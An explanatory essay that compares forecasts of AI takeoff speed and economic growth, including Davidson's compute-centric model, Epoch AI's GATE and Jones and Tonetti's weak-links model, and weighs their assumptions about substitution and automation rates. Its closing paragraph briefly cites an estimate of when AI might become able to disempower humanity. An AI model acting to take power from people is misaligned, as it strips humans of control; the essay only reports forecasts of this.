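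Davidson's 2023 model is the earliest of those compared here. As *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains, it extends an older forecast in which powerful AI arrives once training runs are big enough and algorithms good enough. Davidson added research spending that grows as such AI comes closer, and AI that speeds up research before it can do all of it. His median guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would take 10^36 operations to train with the algorithms of 2020. These were his chances for how long takeoff would last, provided that such AI arrives by 2100:

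| Time from a fifth of the tasks to all of them | All cognitive tasks | The same, if the median requirement is 10^31 | AI research tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Davidson also gave about a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months. Takeoff looks slower in the last column because it is measured from when AI takes over a fifth of AI research, which he expected to happen before AI takes over a fifth of all cognitive work. A lower training requirement makes takeoff faster partly because companies could still expand their training runs quickly by using a larger fraction of the world's chips. If powerful AI takes decades, they will already have made that increase.

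The tasks in his model are strong complements. He guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would make progress 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it 1.8 times as fast. If AI labour is plentiful and people move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling formula gives a σ of about 0.15 for both figures when λ is 1, and about 0.5 when λ is 0.6. Takeoff is still short because the bottlenecks don't last. Effective compute probably grows more than fivefold a year, and AI can soon do the remaining tasks. In his simulations, AI's help with research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

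Davidson thought AI able to do everything was unlikely by 2030, but his estimate that it would require 10^36 operations now looks high. With a 10,000-fold gap, AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks would need 10^32. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. If runs have since grown 4.5-fold a year, and algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the largest runs are now equivalent to a little under 10^30. Yet Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Leading work in one laboratory is not the same as being able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, but the comparison supports the faster column.

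*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, has a similar core mechanism. AI automates tasks in order of the effective compute they require, and the resulting output funds more chips and research. By default, full automation requires about 10^36.5 operations, nearly a million times as many as 20% automation. In Davidson's model, the gap is 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing the gap takes about six years in *GATE* and four in Davidson's model.

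The default σ of 0.61 applies to the tasks that produce the economy's output. It comes from estimates for whole economies, which range from 0.45 to 0.87, and users can set it anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. The model treats research as spending, and because extra money is slow to bring in research talent, a 1% rise in spending raises the growth rate of efficiency by only 0.14%. With a β of 0.32, the returns to spending are 0.44, far below the 1.25 for research effort itself.

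With its default settings, GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion that ends in full automation. Full automation is almost eleven factors of ten beyond the largest training run in 2025, and GATE caps further improvement in algorithms at four (10,000-fold). Better chips can supply five more, and the rest has to come from higher spending. Epoch AI calls the cap highly speculative and allows anything from 50-fold to 100-million-fold.

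GATE also leaves out AI's effect on technology in general. Epoch AI explains that including it would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the model's method of optimising investment handles badly. If growth levels off in the model after full automation, this omission is part of the reason.

### How many years of progress fit into one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start where those models end, with AI that has already taken over AI research. They estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Each year of progress includes the gains from the usual growth in computing, so software improvements have to replace those gains too.

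At the growth rates just used, three years of progress is a gain of about 2,500-fold, or a little over eleven doublings. Whether that fits into a year depends heavily on how fast progress is when the explosion begins. At threefold growth a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles about every seven and a half months. With λ = 0.6, the simple growth equation gives these requirements:

| Returns to research (r) | Initial speed-up needed for three years of progress in one |
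|---|---|
| 3 | about 2.5-fold |
| 1.2 | about 5-fold |
| 0.86 | about 10-fold |

Crossing the threshold isn't enough, because with r at 1.2, their central value, the same gain would take about five years without an initial jump in pace. If the pace first jumps tenfold, r can even be below 1. Substitution matters here mainly because it affects the size of the jump. Scarce experiments limit how much a sudden abundance of AI researchers speeds up progress.

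The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates the automation of coding from improvements in research taste. Scarce experiments limit how much extra coding labour can help, but better taste raises that limit, so the forecast is very sensitive to the recent trend in taste that Jaffe and Sherburn measured.

### Weak links in the whole economy

The most detailed case for a slow acceleration is *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They measure how much automation contributed to American growth and then project the same process forward. Their "weak links" are the tasks that hold back the rest when σ is below 1, and they set σ at 0.3.

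Some of their results need no simulation. If AI became infinitely productive at everything software does today, which is about 2% of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and by less at σ = 0.3. A software intelligence explosion could therefore happen without much immediate effect on GDP. If AI did half of all paid work infinitely well, and that work made up a third of GDP, output would rise by 18% at σ = 0.3, by 50% at 0.5 and 3.4-fold at 0.75. These figures assume that displaced workers stay idle. If they could move freely to all the remaining work, the gain at σ = 0.3 could reach about 78%. Spread over ten years, gains of 18% and 78% would add about 1.7 and 5.8 percentage points to annual growth, after which the effect would end.

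Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which of them machines did in each year, a method they call a "heroic measurement". The automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7% a year.

A firm automates a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. That figure varies from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a February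 talk, puts automation's contribution at around half.

### The flywheel and its speed

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to their model. A fixed share of output funds it, and new ideas follow the growth equation used for algorithms, with λ = 1 and β = 3, so the returns in ideas are only 1/3. But 1% more ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive at each task they do, so the returns in machine productivity are about 1.4, as high as many estimates for software. Pessimism about research therefore doesn't explain the slow growth in their model.

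Whether growth explodes depends on what happens after a 1% rise in output. It pays for 1% more research, which eventually brings about 0.33% more ideas. Those make people and machines more productive, and the extra output pays for more machines. The total effect, in per cent, is

Φ = (1/3) × [0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13] = 0.95

The 0.5 is the effect of ideas on people's productivity. The 0.57 is the machines' share of income, about 36%, divided by the share that goes to people. If Φ is above 1, each round of the loop is bigger than the last. At 0.95, the loop doesn't sustain itself, but it greatly amplifies population growth. If the population grows at rate n, income per person eventually grows at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), which is 19% a year for n = 1%. The economy approaches that rate extremely slowly, and the figure is very sensitive to Φ, falling to 9% if Φ is 0.90.

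The second scenario assumes that every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have. Both simulations start in 2020:

| | Continuing the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
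| Initial growth in income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |

In the faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Charles Jones called this scenario "Moore's Law everywhere" in slides from May 2026 and gave higher growth rates, 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. The dates are hard to take literally because the scenario already has growth above 4% in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate.

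Jones and Tonetti also compare three paths for the last tasks. AI may eventually do all of them, never do the last 3%, or get ever closer to doing all of them. In the slower scenario, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if AI does every task. If AI never does the last 3%, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve.

Even the threshold at Φ = 1 matters little over such a period. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti were still using σ = 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40. Growth exploded in that version, but a rough calculation put infinite income 178 years away, and the model projected income only 4% above trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. By the March version, Φ had fallen below 1 and growth no longer exploded, and the projections were 3% and 13%.

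### What the critics dispute

Critics mainly object that the model treats AI as a continuation of past automation. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, objects to the fixed list of tasks and to projecting a long tail of slow automation from a century of machines that each did one job. AI that learns across tasks could break that pattern, and the data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would barely show it. Jones and Tonetti think people may still do some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, with general-purpose robots arriving around the same time, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

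In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) goes through the model's equations. In the model, new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, even though firms have strong reasons to aim research at their bottlenecks. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so better AI algorithms can't speed up their own improvement separately from everything else. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow by its own rule, and letting AI help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of only replacing them.

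Jones and Tonetti's fixed list of tasks still allows for new methods, because they treat a tractor as a new way of tilling the soil, which people have always done. A growing list might make the forecast even slower, since adding new essential tasks could lower output when tasks are complements. The argument that research can be aimed at bottlenecks is also weaker than it looks, because firms had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century and the measured 1.7% already includes whatever they achieved. Digital workers would not change the model's structure much either, because its machines already replace people completely at automated tasks. They would make a large difference only if they multiplied quickly and could do the remaining tasks.

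The missing AI loop is a more serious problem. Research in the model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so an AI laboratory can't automate its work any sooner than the economy automates nursing and house wiring. Real laboratories are automating their work far ahead of the wider economy. Davidson and colleagues avoid the problem by letting research in different sectors advance separately, which is one reason their simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Jones and Tonetti's model is therefore a serious forecast of GDP if automation stays gradual, but it is of little use for predicting how fast AI will improve.

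### Speed of automation or ease of substitution?

Put on a common scale, the models' assumptions about automation are startlingly far apart. Where a source expects AI to take over everything, the table counts that as leaving 1% of tasks to people:

| Source | Tasks | Share of the remaining human work automated each year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, continuing the past | Whole economy | 1.7% at first |
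| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Whole economy | 4% at first |
| Bayesian Investor, by 2030 | Whatever growth requires | about a third |
| Davidson's median, three years | All cognitive tasks | about 77% |
| Tadepalli, software progress only | AI research | 69% |

Part of the gap is real, because AI research is done on computers and much of the economy's work isn't. But Bayesian Investor extends the trend in METR's time horizons to physical work, which the data don't cover. The relation behind that trend is already weak in some areas outside software. Jones's own counterexample is the driverless car, whose development has taken more than twenty years since the US military's 2005 race for them.

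Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much σ contributes by comparison. They give a shortcut for Φ, in which x is the share of remaining human tasks automated per year and 3% is initial growth in total output:

Φ ≈ [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)] / 3%

Changing σ or x alone, and starting from 2% growth in income per person, gives the following:

| σ | x | Φ | Rough time until infinite income |
|---|---|---|---|
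| 0.3 | 1.7% | 0.98 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.30 | 170 years |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 1.7% | 1.62 | 80 years |
| 0.83 (GATE's upper limit) | 1.7% | 3.5 | 20 years |
| 0.3 | 4% | 2.07 | 47 years |

The times come from a one-equation approximation and are probably too short. For the faster scenario, the approximation gives 23 years, whereas the full simulation takes about 40. Still, replacing 0.3 with GATE's 0.61 produces an explosion in a model that otherwise has none, but hardly affects the next two decades. By the same approximation, growth in 2040 would be about 2.7%, far below 30%.

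The row for 0.83, an apparent exception, conflicts with history. If people's tasks had disappeared at 1.7% a year and σ were 0.75, the combined effect of people's productivity at their own tasks and all other influences on productivity, excluding better machines, would have had to decline by at least 4.3% a year since 1950. At σ = 0.5 the minimum decline is 0.9% a year, and at 0.3 it is 0.1%. A higher σ fits history only if automation was slower than the rate estimated from ChatGPT's lists. With σ = 0.5, an automation rate of about 1.25% brings the minimum decline to 0.1%, and Φ is then 1.0, almost the same as before. Φ is also about 1 in a later version, for which Bayesian Investor reports a lower σ of 0.2 and a faster automation rate of about 2%.

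So σ and the automation rate largely offset each other in any version of the model that has to reproduce past growth. Most of the disagreement about the coming decades must therefore come from whether AI automates tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

### The models side by side

| Model | Main inputs | σ | Full automation? | Shape and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Computing, algorithms, research spending | About 0.15–0.5, implied by his speed-ups | Yes | Even odds of under three years from a fifth of cognitive tasks to all |
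| Davidson and Houlden | Algorithms, with chips fixed | None stated; AI does all the research | From the start | About 60% for over three years of progress in one |
| AI Futures Project | Coding, experiments, research taste | Taste multiplies the value of experiments | Yes | 51% for an explosion from taste alone, before the new trend |
| GATE | Computing, algorithms, capital, labour | 0.61 (0.17–0.83) | Yes, at about 10^36.5 operations | Users choose; algorithms alone can't get there by default |
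| Davidson and colleagues | Research and production by sector | 1 | Software research only | Singularity within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti, past continues | Capital, labour, ideas | 0.3 | Optional | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computers | Capital, labour, ideas | 0.3 | Optional | Growth near 10% in 2040, possible explosion before 2060 |

The last column mixes three outcomes: what AI can do, how efficient algorithms are, and how much the economy produces. Davidson's three years and Jones and Tonetti's 2.5% could in principle both be right if businesses adopted capable AI very slowly. But the slower simulation would then have to hold even though AI could already do every cognitive task, and at σ = 0.3 automating those tasks alone would raise output by 18%.

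### Where named forecasters stand

Charles Jones's slides sum up his outlook as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that the risks may come quickly even if the benefits come slowly. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, an attacker has to break only one link. AI that is superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system long before it doubles growth.

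Some economists expect AI to have little economic effect in the near term. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that it would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. As Jones and Tonetti recount, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year. After ten years, productivity would be at most about 1% higher by Acemoglu's estimate and about 7% higher by Aghion and Bunel's.

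In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expected a much sharper change. His best guess was that, unless people chose to go slower, AI would go from being able to do every cognitive task to being far better than people at nearly all of them in less than a year, because so much AI labour would be available for research. He also gave about a 15% chance, which he called especially shaky, that AI would still be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy (about 3% of world output) when it became able to disempower humanity. In that case, a forecast of modest productivity gains could stay accurate almost until AI gained that ability.
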